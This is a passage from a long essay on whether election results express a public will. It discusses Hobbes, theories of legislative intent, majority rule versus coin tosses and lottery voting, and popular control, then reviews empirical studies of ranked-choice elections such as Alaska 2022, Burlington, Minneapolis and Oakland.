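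Kornhauser and Sager (2004), two legal scholars, group Pettit with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin as theorists who want to treat a political community as a person and hold it, rather than its individual members, accountable for reasoned choices. They say that cases like the budget confound that aim. Pettit himself doesn't want democracy to rest on a common will. *The General Will, the Common Good, and a Democracy of Standards* (Pettit 2019) rejects Rousseau's version of that idea and defends a democracy in which a shared sense of the common good constrains what the state may do.

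### Hobbes's assembly and crowd

Ingham describes a different account of when many people have one will, from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes's *On the Citizen* (1642). Hobbes held that in a democracy, sovereign power belongs to an assembly in which every citizen has the right to vote, and the will of the people is whatever that assembly declares in the laws it passes by majority vote. Outside the assembly, he thought, the same citizens are only a crowd, which has no will and does not act, whatever its members want as individuals.

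On Hobbes's account, the vote creates the assembly's will, so there is no earlier will that the result could misrepresent. This protects Hobbes from most of Riker's objections. A different voting rule might have produced a different result, but the assembly's will is whatever its own rule produces. Pettit has argued that paradoxes like the discursive dilemma are a special problem for direct democracy of the kind Rousseau described. Ingham disagrees, and cites Hobbes, whose theory of direct democracy doesn't depend on any fixed relation between citizens' preferences and the laws they pass.

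An assembly has a preference in the budget example, but the example is still a problem for it. If the assembly passes both increases and rejects the tax, nobody can carry out all of its decisions. It has to vote again or let the treasury choose which decisions to ignore. An assembly that meets regularly can vote again the next day, but voters generally have to wait for someone to call another vote.

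Modern voters fall somewhere between Hobbes's two cases, the crowd and the assembly. They don't meet, and they can't propose or amend anything on polling day. But unlike a crowd, they act on the same day under one legal rule, and the outcome binds them. They come closest to an assembly in a referendum that makes law.

Even if an election counts as an assembly, on Hobbes's view the people have willed only what they declared. In Kosovo in June 2026, voters divided 120 seats, giving 53 to Albin Kurti's party, without instructing the other 67 members which government to support. In Britain in 2016, voters declared that the country should leave the European Union, but not on what terms. Politicians who say that the will of the people requires a particular coalition or treaty are assuming a public will that exists apart from the declaration, which Hobbes denied that a crowd could have.

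### Is a legislature a "they" or an "it"?

Lawyers have a version of this argument about legislatures. Judges often interpret an unclear law by asking what the legislature intended, and some scholars think this question has no answer. The title of a 1992 article by the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, became the slogan for their position. The article describes legislative intent as "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression".

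Shepsle had two main reasons for doubting that Congress has a collective intent. Majority preferences in Congress may form a cycle, in which case the law that passes depends on who set the agenda. And even when a majority clearly prefers a bill to the existing law, each member may have a different reason. One may think a health bill will work, while another thinks it won't but wants to be seen doing something.

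Lupia and McCubbins (2005), in *Lost in Translation*, answer the first reason by pointing out that Arrow's theorem implies nothing about how often majority preferences in Congress form a cycle. They add that the theorems about majority voting assume that legislators are certain of the consequences of their votes and have unlimited resources for changing the law. With more realistic assumptions, an observer can sometimes infer what the majority meant. If changing a law takes time and effort, for example, the members who change it presumably think the change is worth the effort.

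Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees with Shepsle that Congress has almost no intentions, but thinks Shepsle gave the wrong explanation. Adding up individual attitudes is neither enough for a shared intention nor necessary for one. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side through a park have matching intentions, but they aren't taking a walk together. To do that, each must intend that *they* walk and know that the other intends it too, and they must try to coordinate, for instance by keeping pace. And a corporation can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its members have never heard of, because they share an intention to leave legal strategy to its general counsel.

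Doerfler argues that Congress has no such arrangement. Its members share an intention to enact a text if it gets enough votes, but most of them don't read the text, and they haven't agreed to treat the views of its sponsors or drafters as their own. If a committee drafts a bill and members then amend it on the floor, Congress has no way to reconcile what the committee meant with what the amenders meant. Doerfler allows some exceptions. For example, Congress has passed a law under which "person" in its statutes normally includes companies, so it is fair to say that Congress intends that meaning when it uses the word.

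Collins and Tan defend the opposite conclusion, with Australia's parliament as their main example. They think a legislature's intention depends on what its procedures have committed it to, not on whether its members share an intention. In the Australian lower house, a bill arrives with a memorandum explaining the reasons for it, a minister makes a speech in its favour, members debate it and propose amendments, and then they vote. The memorandum, the speech, committee reports, the text and all existing statutes together form what they call the legislature's rational point of view. An unclear clause means whatever best fits those commitments. In their view, the legislature has reasons even if individual members are ignorant or insincere, or vote at random.

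This conclusion fits how courts already work. They assume that a new law overrides an older one that contradicts it, which makes sense if a single body made both. The argument is weakest on what belongs to the parliament's point of view. Collins and Tan offer minimal, moderate and broad lists, the last two including parliamentary debates, and leave the choice to legal theorists and judges. If two judges can reasonably choose different lists and so reach different intentions, it's less clear that either has discovered something the parliament already had in mind. According to a review of the article in Jotwell, American lawyers of most schools still doubt that any rich form of legislative intent exists.

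### From legislators to voters

Shepsle's reasons apply to electorates at least as well as to Congress. Voters have more varied motives than a few hundred legislators do, and they don't have to explain them. Lupia and McCubbins' reply also applies, since Arrow's theorem proves no more about a particular electorate than about a particular Congress. But the inference from effort is much weaker for electorates. Legislators can leave a law unchanged, while a general election is held on schedule and someone will fill the office even if voters care little for any of the candidates.

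Doerfler's test is harder for voters to pass than it looks. Most of them probably share one intention, to elect whoever wins under the rules. That is enough to say that they elected Peltola together, as members of Congress pass a bill together, but not that they meant anything further by it, because they haven't authorised anyone to decide what their votes meant. Theresa May and Albin Kurti interpreted results as if they had that authority, but voters had given them only offices and seats. The size of an electorate is another problem. *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* doubts that even a legislature of several hundred can meet the conditions for shared intention that philosophers designed for small groups, and August's special election in Alaska had 188,582 voters.

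Collins and Tan's defence is the most hopeful one for legislatures but the least useful for electorates, because it relies on a parliament having rules that require it to give reasons and record them. A ballot paper has no accompanying statement of reasons. Voters hear plenty of reasons during a campaign, but no procedure makes any of them the electorate's own. Collins and Tan exclude news reports and members' private notes from the legislature's point of view for a similar reason. A law that voters pass by referendum does join a body of commitments, but those commitments belong to the state, whose courts and legislators have to make the law fit with them.

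A less demanding idea of a group will may suit voters better. The philosopher Michael Bratman suggested that an institution might act intentionally without a person's coherent web of attitudes, if its members share preferences about procedure. Flanagan (2025), in *Collective Mental Action*, thinks that even this condition is too strict for legislatures and gives individual members of the minority a veto. Flanagan proposes that a majority's preferences about procedure are enough, and that a statute expresses the legislature's will, which need not be as consistent as an intention. An electorate whose members mostly accept the voting rule could have a will in this sense. It could will two spending increases and no tax, but officials would learn no more from that than from Hobbes's declaration.

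The oldest and simplest view is that a group intends whatever enough of its members intend. Tan (2024), in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, written without Collins, defends a version of it for legislatures. This view is the easiest to apply to voters because it requires no organisation. "The public wants to leave the war" then means that most people do, and a good survey can show whether that's true. Collins and Tan object that such a total is only a statistical summary of individuals and gives no reason to credit the group itself with an intention. That may not matter much for voters, since we can find out whether most people oppose the war without deciding whether the public is an agent.

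Doerfler treats legislative intent as a useful fiction. Children playing cops and robbers may say that Mary has a gun, and within the game this is right if she is holding a suitable twig. Judges can likewise pretend that a statute has a single author and ask what that author would have meant by it. This works for statutes because the text is long enough to limit what the imaginary author could have meant. Someone who imagines a single voter behind Peltola's victory has only one name to interpret, and could attribute almost any opinion to that voter.

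## Results as fair decisions and as popular control, without a public will

Alaskans who voted for Palin or Begich in August 2022 had to accept Peltola as their representative, whether or not Alaskans had a collective will, and most people would say they also had a duty to accept her. A decision with this kind of authority binds people because of how it was made, and it can bind them even if it is a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* similarly notes that a legitimate state may fail to produce a just society. If a result doesn't have to be right to have authority, perhaps it doesn't have to express a public will either.

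### An equal say

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the fact that citizens disagree about what to do but often need to do one thing together. A town can't both build a bypass and leave the fields alone. The townspeople can't hand the decision to whoever has the best judgement, because they also disagree about who that is. Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that majority voting respects people who disagree, since it gives everyone's opinion some weight and nobody's more than anyone else's. On his account, unlike Rousseau's, outvoted citizens can go on thinking that the bypass is a bad idea.

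The philosopher Thomas Christiano adds a reason to obey the result. He argues that people understand their own interests better than other people's, and that their ideas of justice tend to suit themselves. Someone who sets a vote aside in favour of their own judgement therefore publicly treats their fellow citizens as inferiors. On this view, the winners can tell a Palin supporter, "You had as much say as we did, and ignoring the result would mean claiming more."

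A majority cycle doesn't weaken this argument, which doesn't depend on a collective preference, but agenda control does. Riker objected that agenda control hides what voters want. Someone who cares about an equal say can object more simply that it gives whoever sets the order of the votes a much larger say than everyone else.

### Why not toss a coin?

A coin toss also treats everyone equally, and it is quicker and cheaper than an election. If a vote has authority because it treats people equally, a coin toss would seem to have just as much.

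The usual reply is that a coin flip treats people equally only because it gives none of them any influence over the result. Suppose three people vote on a proposal, and each is equally likely to be for or against it, independently of the others. If a coin decides, each person gets their way half the time. Under majority rule, a voter gets their way whenever at least one of the other two agrees, which happens three times in four. Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor showed in 1969 that no other threshold for passing a proposal does better by this measure.

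But the advantage shrinks quickly as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters, each person gets their way 54 percent of the time, and with 100,001 voters, about 50.1 percent. In a large electorate, majority rule does much better than a coin only when opinion is lopsided. If 60 percent of people want the bypass, a vote satisfies 60 percent of them, while a coin satisfies 50 percent on average. That is a good reason to prefer the vote, but it depends on the value of satisfying more people, which goes beyond treating them equally.

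Lottery voting, which elects the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot, makes the objection harder to answer. In August 2022, Peltola would have had about a 40 percent chance of winning, Palin 31 percent and Begich 29 percent. Each voter would have had an equal, nonzero say, because each ballot would have added the same amount to its first choice's chance. The philosopher Ben Saunders argued in 2010 that political equality alone therefore doesn't require majority rule. Lottery voting is even fairer in one way, because a group with 40 percent of the votes would win about 40 percent of the time instead of never.

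The philosopher David Estlund thinks this shows that fairness isn't enough, and that a procedure must also tend to produce good decisions. Mackie compares this to criminal trials. Courts should treat suspects equally, and tossing a coin would do that, but among the systems that treat suspects equally, people want the one that is best at telling the guilty from the innocent.

Estlund doesn't conclude that the wisest people should rule, because he holds that any justification of power has to be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, and they would dispute any list of the wise. *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* defends "normative consent", the idea that someone who would be wrong to refuse consent is bound as if they had given it. Estlund uses this to explain why people who never agreed to a system must obey it. On this view, the winners can tell a losing voter that the system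 is fair and decides better than chance, and that the voter would have been wrong to refuse to join it.

This answers the coin toss objection, but it makes an election's authority depend partly on whether voters do better than chance. The doubts about competence that affect the jury theorem therefore return, although Estlund needs much less than the theorem's near-certainty that the majority is right.

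### Disagreement about what is fair

Even people who accept the argument from an equal say may disagree about which procedure provides it. All four of the Alaska counts treat voters alike, but they elect two different people. If a Begich supporter objects that head-to-head comparison is the fairest method, it is reasonable to reply that Alaska had already adopted an instant runoff, since a state has to use some method and changing it after the votes are in would be worse. But then part of the result's authority comes from the earlier decision to adopt the rule.

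Dietrich, in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, proposes asking people which procedure they think is right, then choosing the option that wins under the preferred procedures of the most people. Suppose 45 percent of Alaskans favour head-to-head comparison, 30 percent plurality rule and 25 percent an instant runoff. Head-to-head comparison, the most popular procedure, elects Begich. But plurality rule and the instant runoff both elect Peltola, so 55 percent of people would have to admit that she won by the method they think right, and Dietrich's rule elects her. Someone can reject Dietrich's rule too, which raises the same question again, but the proposal still shows that people can agree on a winner without agreeing on how to choose one.

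An equal say is also worth less to people who never win. Suppose a town has two communities that want opposite things on every question, and one has 60 percent of the votes. The smaller community loses every time, although every ballot counts equally. Christiano accepts that such a permanent minority limits the majority's authority.

### Decisions that come with reasons

The political scientists Patty and Penn, in *Social Choice and Legitimacy*, trace a decision's authority to the explanation officials give for it. They begin with a 2004 case in which all nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that severe gerrymandering, meaning the drawing of districts to disadvantage a party, is incompatible with democracy. A plurality nevertheless held that courts could not police it because there was no clear standard for a fair map. Judges and litigants in that case and an earlier one had proposed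 six standards, including compact districts and a requirement that a majority of votes be able to win a majority of seats.

Patty and Penn think most political decisions are like this. They apply Arrow's theorem to aims as well as to voters. A district map may rank first for compactness and last for neutrality between parties, much as a candidate may be first on one ballot and last on another, and combining the rankings may produce a cycle. Often there is then no best choice, so in their view officials owe people an explanation of the choice they made.

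Nothing much would follow if any explanation would do. Nou, in *The Possible Dream*, a review of the book, summarises what Patty and Penn require. Officials must rely on a stated principle for comparing the options. Each step of their reasoning must be consistent with that principle and follow from the earlier steps, and they must explain why they left other options out. When the principle ranks every pair of options, this comes to two tests:

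- Each option that officials move to must beat all the options they have already considered.
- Each option that they never considered must lose to one that they did.

The war example has a cycle. A fourth option could be the same escalation at twice the cost because the government hires a bad contractor.

| Share of voters | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Keep | Escalate | Overpriced | End |
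| One third | Escalate | Overpriced | End | Keep |
| One third | End | Keep | Escalate | Overpriced |

Suppose the principle is that one option beats another if a majority prefers it. Keeping the policy, escalating and ending the war still form a cycle, and each of the three passes the tests. For example, officials can defend keeping the policy by considering escalating first and then moving to keeping the policy, which beats it. The options they left out, ending the war and the overpriced escalation, both lose to escalating.

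The overpriced escalation fails. It beats only ending the war, so officials would have to start from ending the war. But that leaves out escalating at the normal cost, which beats both. If a minister held a single vote between ending the war and the overpriced plan, the minister could boast that two thirds of the public supported the plan, but the plan still couldn't be justified.

The budget that the chair led the council of three to adopt, vote by vote, also fails the tests. It spends 16.7 million each on schools and roads, and it loses to the first of the five budgets the council considered. No sequence of the five budgets justifies ending at 16.7 million each or at 7.2 million each, but some sequence justifies each of the other three. Patty and Penn (2014) show more generally that an explanation can always be found for some choice, but not for every choice.

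An official can therefore tell a losing voter something like, "No choice would have satisfied every majority, and here is our reasoning, which you can check." The voter may be unimpressed, because two thirds of the public would rather end the war than keep the present policy, and the official could have defended ending it equally well. The theory rules out bad choices, but officials still have to pick one of the good ones for some other reason.

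The larger worry is about the principle. Nou notes that Patty and Penn don't say what it should be. If officials may choose it after deciding, the tests will rule out very few decisions. Nou reports that Patty and Penn prefer the American courts' strictest test for laws to the most lenient one, partly because a merely hypothetical reason can be enough to uphold a law under the lenient test.

The theory also fits governments better than elections, since voters give no reasons on a ballot. It applies well to British ministers' decisions after the 2016 referendum. Ministers could cite the 52 percent vote to leave to explain why they rejected remaining in the European Union, but Patty and Penn's condition would also require them to name a principle for comparing the ways of leaving and show how their own version compared with the rest.

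### Control by many majorities at once

People often talk about "the majority" as if it were a definite group. *Complexities of Majority Voting* accepts this for groups defined by race or religion, but it defines majorities by how people vote on each question. By that definition, any group of 51 or more people among 101 is a majority, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ such groups, more than a million trillion trillion.

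Ingham (2019), in *Rule by Multiple Majorities*, argues that popular control doesn't require a single popular will, because many overlapping majorities can have control at once. Roughly, a majority controls a policy when officials would respond if its members agreed on a change and cared enough to base their votes on it. Because this condition concerns what officials would do, several majorities that want different things can meet it, even if only one of them ever gets its way.

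Dividing money is the hardest case for popular control, because some majority always prefers another division. *Social Choice and Popular Control* (Ingham 2016) shows that majorities can still have control in a game where an incumbent only redistributes money. A simpler game with made-up numbers shows how this is possible.

An official has 90 dollars to divide among three voters, Ann, Bob and Cal, and wants another term more than any particular division. The voters first decide what they will reward, then the official divides the money, and then they vote. The official needs two of the three votes to stay in office. A challenger would behave in the same way, so voters lose nothing by voting for one.

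1. Suppose all three voters will re-elect the official only for an equal split. The official gives them 30 dollars each, because anything else means losing office.
2. The official might think of giving Ann and Bob 45 each to win their votes. But they will already have the money when they vote, and they lose nothing by electing the challenger, so they can keep to their standard. The official can foresee this and doesn't try.
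3. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob will re-elect the official only if they get 45 each and Cal gets nothing. The official does as they want. Ann and Cal could have done the same, and so could Bob and Cal.

All three pairs therefore have control at once. For every division, some pair would prefer a different one, yet the policy doesn't have to cycle. The equal split lasts as long as no pair agrees on a different standard, and the official keeps to it because any pair could end their career. If voters could dismiss the official only if a hundred dice also landed the right way, as in Ingham's objection to Riker, the official would have no such reason to keep to it.

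Voters can control an official this way only if they judge the whole division of the money. If each looks only at their own share, Cal can offer to support the official for 40 dollars, Ann can offer to do it for 35, and so on, until the votes are almost free and the official keeps most of the money. John Ferejohn described this problem in 1986. Voters in a large country can't meet to agree on a standard, so control depends on parties, unions, newspapers or shared ideas of fairness to supply one. It also requires a decent alternative, since voters who dread the challenger can't credibly threaten to replace the official.

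A second difficulty is that Ann and Bob's control includes the power to leave Cal with nothing. Pettit also bases legitimacy on control, but in *On the People's Terms* (2012) he requires that citizens share that control equally. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* explains that the use of state power matters so much because a state has no acceptable alternative to staying in existence. It therefore doesn't impose its own will on its members merely by existing, and the remaining question is who directs it.

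Ingham can reply that Cal belongs to two of the three pairs and so also shares in control. The winners can tell Cal, "You lost this time, but our official would have to listen if you and one of us wanted something else." This matters a good deal if Ann or Bob might join Cal. If they never would, perhaps because Cal belongs to a group that both despise, Cal has control in name only.

### Do cycles protect minorities?

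Whether losers can expect to find partners therefore matters, and some political scientists think majority cycles allow them to. In *Pluralism and Social Choice*, Miller (1983) noticed that pluralists and social choice theorists value opposite patterns of preferences. Pluralists hold that democracy is safest when people's loyalties cut across each other, so that opponents on religion may be allies on taxes. Social choice theorists associate the same mixture of preferences with cycles. Miller concluded that cycles help to keep democracy stable, because losers who can hope to win the same issue later have a reason to stay loyal to the system. Grofman and Uhlaner call this general willingness to accept the rules "system stability" and distinguish it from the stability of particular outcomes.

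Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part II* illustrates the idea with factions. If there are only two, the smaller can do nothing, but if two of three factions join forces, the third can always offer one of them a better deal. James Madison argued in 1787 that a large republic would contain too many factions for any one to dominate.

*Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller 1992) gives a short proof that a cycle excludes permanent losers. Suppose the number of voters is odd and no voter's ranking has ties. A permanent loser is a voter who, on every pair of options, prefers the one the majority rejects. If there is such a voter, the majority's ordering is the reverse of theirs. Since the voter's ordering is transitive, so is the majority's, and there can be no cycle. The same argument excludes permanent winners, who agree with the majority on every pair.

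But "not a permanent loser" means very little here. Suppose 90 of 101 voters split evenly among three orderings of three tax plans, producing a majority cycle, and all put a fourth plan last. The other 11 belong to a religious minority that the first three plans treat badly, and they put the fourth plan first. Members of the minority are on the winning side in some comparisons among the plans they dislike, but the fourth plan loses to each of the others by 90 to 11. Miller acknowledges a related problem, that a voter can lose comparisons between options that would never be chosen and still be fully satisfied with the final result.

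Losers can have hope even without cycles. In Miller's example, three voters rank four options x, v, y, z; y, v, x, z; and z, v, y, x. The majority's ordering is v, y, x, z, with no cycle, yet each voter wins some pairwise comparisons and loses others.

Mackie objects that Miller's claims conflict. If cycles let an extreme minority win on the same issue, any policy might win, including ones that nearly everyone hates, and people would resent this more than they would enjoy the chance of winning. If results instead stay near the centre, as Miller also believes, an extreme minority will rarely win. Mackie adds that coalitions can change without cycles. If five voters are placed like the dots on the five face of a die, the voter in the middle can form six different majorities of three, and all of them choose the policy in the middle.

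Mackie's objection is strong for policies on which most people's preferences cluster around a centre, but weaker for disputes over dividing money, where they do not. A losing group can also find a partner most easily in these disputes, because it has something to offer.

The political scientist Anthony McGann uses cycles to answer a common criticism of majority rule, that minorities are safer if a law needs more than a simple majority. Suppose eight voters sit at the corners of a triangle, three at A, three at B and two at C, and each prefers policies closer to their own corner.

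| Votes needed | Who can pass a change | What happens to the two voters at C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two corners together | They can offer a deal to A or to B |
| 6 | A and B together | Nobody needs their votes |
| 7 | Only all three corners | They can block any change, and so can A and B |

C has as much bargaining power as A or B when five votes are needed, but none when six are needed. When seven are needed, any policy inside the triangle stays in place once in force, however unfair to C. More generally, McGann proves that raising the threshold can only add to the policies a voter is unable to help overturn, so the worst policy a voter might be stuck with gets no better and may get worse.

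That proof compares worst cases for people who don't know what the existing law will be. A minority that already has the law on its side may be much safer if the law is hard to change. The voters at C will want the threshold to be seven if a constitution protects their religion, but five if existing law bans it. Supporters of civil rights in the American South likewise had reason to want a lower threshold when a Senate minority used filibusters to block their bills.

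McGann and Miller could advise a losing voter to look for someone on the winning side who wants something from them. A Begich voter in 2022 could have found such a person fairly easily. If two communities disagree about everything, the smaller one could not, and it would need some protection other than its votes.

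## How often the counting rule changes the winner

Begich lost in August 2022 partly because of how Alaska counted the ballots. If such cases are rare, defenders of majority preference such as Mackie can treat this one as an exception, and people who say that most voters preferred the winner will usually be right. If they are common, such statements depend as much on the rule as on the voters, as Riker feared. Riker had to rely on reconstructions of voters' preferences, such as the one for the 1860 election. Since then, instant-runoff elections have produced records of voters' actual rankings, and researchers have recounted thousands of elections under other rules.

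### Is there usually a Condorcet winner?

The phrase "what the majority prefers" is easiest to defend when one candidate beats every rival head-to-head. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for such a candidate in four collections of ballots.

| Ballots | Contests | With a Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 | 99.6% |
| Australia, mayors and state legislators | 328 | 328 | 100% |
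| Scotland, local councils | 1,070 | 1,056 | 98.7% |
| Polls on a free internet voting service | 22,309 | 16,425 | 73.6% |

Of the American contests, 28 chose officers of the American Psychological Association and the rest were for public office. Only 16 of the 1,936 elections in the first three rows, less than one percent, lacked a Condorcet winner. If every ranking were equally likely, about 25 percent of large elections with five candidates, the average number in the American data, would lack a Condorcet winner. These figures fit well with Mackie's claim that real voters' rankings resemble one another.

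The internet polls fit Riker's view better, but they are much smaller. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots. More options create more chances for a cycle. Fewer ballots make ties more likely, and a tie can also keep any option from beating all the others. If each of 34 people is equally likely to prefer either of two options, they will split evenly about 14 percent of the time. A poll without a Condorcet winner therefore did not necessarily have a cycle.

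Having many voters seems to make a Condorcet winner more likely, even outside politics. In *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, Hansen built elections among seven musical artists from Yahoo users' ratings, with about a hundred times as many voters as earlier studies. Few of these elections lacked a single Condorcet winner.

### Do the rules elect that candidate?

A Condorcet winner can lose, as Begich did. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) covers only instant-runoff elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices, 182 in all. This restriction matters because a candidate with more than half of the first choices wins under plurality rule, in an instant runoff and in every head-to-head comparison, so these rules all pick the same winner. In another American collection, 228 of 421 elections had such a candidate.

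Even in the harder sample, the instant runoff elected the Condorcet winner in 179 of the 181 elections that had one. The exceptions were Alaska and the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Spoilers, meaning losing candidates whose removal would change the winner, appeared in those two elections and in one with a majority cycle. In all three, another candidate beat the official winner head-to-head and would have won if only those two had remained in the race.

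The Borda count does slightly worse by this measure. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, recounted the 421 elections under five versions of the Borda count, which differ in how they score ballots that leave some candidates unranked and in how many extra points a first place earns. All five elected the same candidate in 384 elections. Depending on the version, they failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 2.6 to 5.5 percent of the 419 elections that had one. In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president, for example, all five versions would have elected Crowley, although Richards had 192 more first choices, won the instant runoff and beat each rival head-to-head.

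A candidate with a majority of first choices can lose because of how short ballots are scored. In a 2022 election for the Alaska House, Sarah Vance had 52 percent of the first choices, but 3,907 of Vance's 4,960 voters ranked nobody else. Vance loses to Louis Flora under one version, which gives a single-name ballot one point instead of the three that a first place earns on a full ballot. This was the only election of the 421 in which a majority's first choice lost under more than one version.

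An instant runoff can elect the candidate with the lowest Borda score, or the one whom the fewest voters rank first or second. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, reduced 401 American and 325 Australian elections to the last three candidates and found such a result in only two elections from each country. An instant runoff can't elect the candidate with the fewest first choices. Ties aside, it also can't elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head comparison, because that candidate would lose the final round.

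They also simulated elections in which voters and candidates have positions on a line or in a plane. Most of the failure rates were below 5 percent. The highest came from a strongly polarised electorate in which about a third of voters named only one candidate, where 21 percent of the instant runoffs elected the candidate farthest from the voters on average. Real elections have so far looked much more like the simulations with low failure rates. But in two of the four elections that McCune and Wilson found, in Moab, Utah, and Hunters Hill, Australia, both in 2021, a centrist with few first choices was eliminated early and a Condorcet winner lost.

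### Spoilers when several seats are at stake

Scottish councils fill several seats at once by the single transferable vote, a relative of the instant runoff. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, any votes above the quota pass in fractions to those voters' next choices, and the candidates with the fewest votes drop out until the seats are full. In *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2026) recounted 999 such elections with each losing candidate removed in turn, and in 49 of them at least one removal changed who won.

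The number depends heavily on the rule. It falls to 24 under Meek's version of the system, which recalculates the quota as ballots run out of names. It is 105 if each ballot counts only for its first choice, which is the nearest thing to plurality rule for several seats. Under the Borda count, it is 44 or 165, depending on how many points unranked candidates get.

Removing even a very minor candidate can change who wins. In an Edinburgh ward in 2022, voters elected four councillors from ten candidates, and Bandel, a Green, took the last seat from Wood, a Liberal Democrat, by 2,383.7 votes to 2,337.8. An independent named McNamara had 17 of the more than 13,000 first-choice votes. Without McNamara, the order of eliminations and the size of the transfers would have changed, and Wood would have won the seat. Each of the six losing candidates in this ward was a spoiler. Across all 999 elections,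 though, only 49 of the 3,473 winners would have lost their seats if a single losing candidate had been removed.

### Burlington, Minneapolis and Oakland

Besides Alaska, three American elections appear again and again in this research.

| Election | Plurality rule | Instant runoff | Condorcet winner | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Wright | Kiss | Montroll | Montroll |
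| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Worlobah | Worlobah | None | Arab |
| Oakland school director, 2022 | Resnick | Hutchinson | None | Resnick or Hutchinson |

In Burlington, the last three candidates were Kurt Wright, a Republican, with 3,297 first choices, Bob Kiss, a Progressive, with 2,982, and Andy Montroll, a Democrat, with 2,554. Under the instant-runoff rule, officials eliminated Montroll, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. But Montroll was the most common second choice among both Wright's and Kiss's supporters. In the ballots that Graham-Squire and McCune print, he beats Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Three reasonable rules therefore produce different winners, with plurality electing Wright, instant runoff electing Kiss and head-to-head comparison electing Montroll. Burlington later repealed its instant-runoff system.

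Minneapolis had a majority cycle, in which Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon head to head by 4,324 to 4,099, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Gordon had the fewest first choices of the three and was eliminated, so Worlobah won the seat. Fewer voters had ranked Worlobah first or second than either of the other two, and this is one of two American cases of this kind that McCune and Wilson found.

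The Minneapolis cycle may be partly due to the ballot, which let voters rank only three of the five candidates. Someone who ranked the two weakest candidates and then Arab could not record a preference between Gordon and Worlobah. With margins as small as 19 votes, a few more rankings could have removed the cycle.

Oakland's ballots had room for every candidate, so the cycle there is harder to attribute to limited ballot space. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, calls it the first documented ranked-choice election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank every candidate. It was also the first ranked-choice election in the United States in which a counting error put the wrong person in office. The software left 235 ballots out of the first real round because their first place was blank or held a write-in candidate. This eliminated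 Mike Hutchinson, and Nick Resnick took office. After officials found the mistake, Resnick resigned and a judge let Hutchinson take the seat.

Even in the corrected count, no candidate beat both rivals. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322. The Borda winner depends on how blank rankings are scored. If candidates left off a ballot get no points, Resnick wins with 24,517 points to Hutchinson's 23,743. If a ballot that names only one candidate gives one point to each of the other two, Hutchinson wins with 29,329 to Manigo's 29,190, and Resnick comes last.

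Resnick could also have won the instant runoff with slightly less support. Manigo had only 37 fewer first choices than Hutchinson. If 40 voters who ranked Resnick first and Manigo second had swapped the two, Manigo would have survived the first round, Hutchinson would have been eliminated instead, and Resnick would have beaten Manigo. Graham-Squire and McCune found that a losing candidate could have won this way in only two of their 182 elections.

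A few changed votes would have broken either cycle. If ten Minneapolis voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In Oakland, a similar change by 25 voters who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson would have made Hutchinson the Condorcet winner. These cases fit the pattern that Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) found in 521 single-seat elections, where counting methods disagreed more often the closer an election was to a tie.

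### Plurality rule is the outlier

So far the evidence favours Mackie, but most of it compares rules that use rankings. Comparisons with plurality rule, which the vast majority of American elections use, support him less. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports how often pairs of rules pick the same winner in a large collection of real elections. An instant runoff and a plurality vote followed by a runoff between the top two agree in 96 percent of them, but the Borda count and plurality rule agree in only 74 percent. Fox and Bruyns cite a study of American ranked-choice elections in which the Borda count and plurality rule agreed about 76 percent of the time.

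The 2008 election for executive of Pierce County, Washington, is clearer evidence against plurality rule than a disagreement with the Borda count, which also makes odd choices. Among the last three candidates, Shawn Bunney led with 118,690 first choices, followed by Pat McCarthy with 92,208 and Goings with about 77,400. But in head-to-head comparisons on the same ballots, Bunney lost to McCarthy by about 4,100 votes and to Goings by about 5,900. The county used an instant runoff, which elected McCarthy, the Condorcet winner, whereas plurality rule would have elected Bunney. Plurality rule would also have elected Wright in Burlington, where he led on first choices but lost head-to-head to both Kiss and Montroll.

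The cause is a split vote, in which two candidates appeal to the same people and divide their first choices, so a third candidate whom most voters like less can finish ahead of both. McCune and Wilson note that plurality rule elects a candidate who loses every head-to-head comparison much more often than any commonly studied ranked rule does. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), which uses elections simulated from an American survey, treats plurality rule as the worst case because it tends to elect more extreme candidates. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 real elections, half of them political, and ranks instant runoffs and Condorcet methods as the best performers.

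These recounts probably overstate how often plurality rule would go wrong in practice, because they use first choices from ballots that let voters safely support a favourite and name a backup. In a real plurality election, some Goings supporters would have voted for McCarthy to stop Bunney, and Goings might not have run. Plurality ballots record only one name, so checking the result of a plurality election requires a survey.

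### Who was on the ballot, and who ranked them

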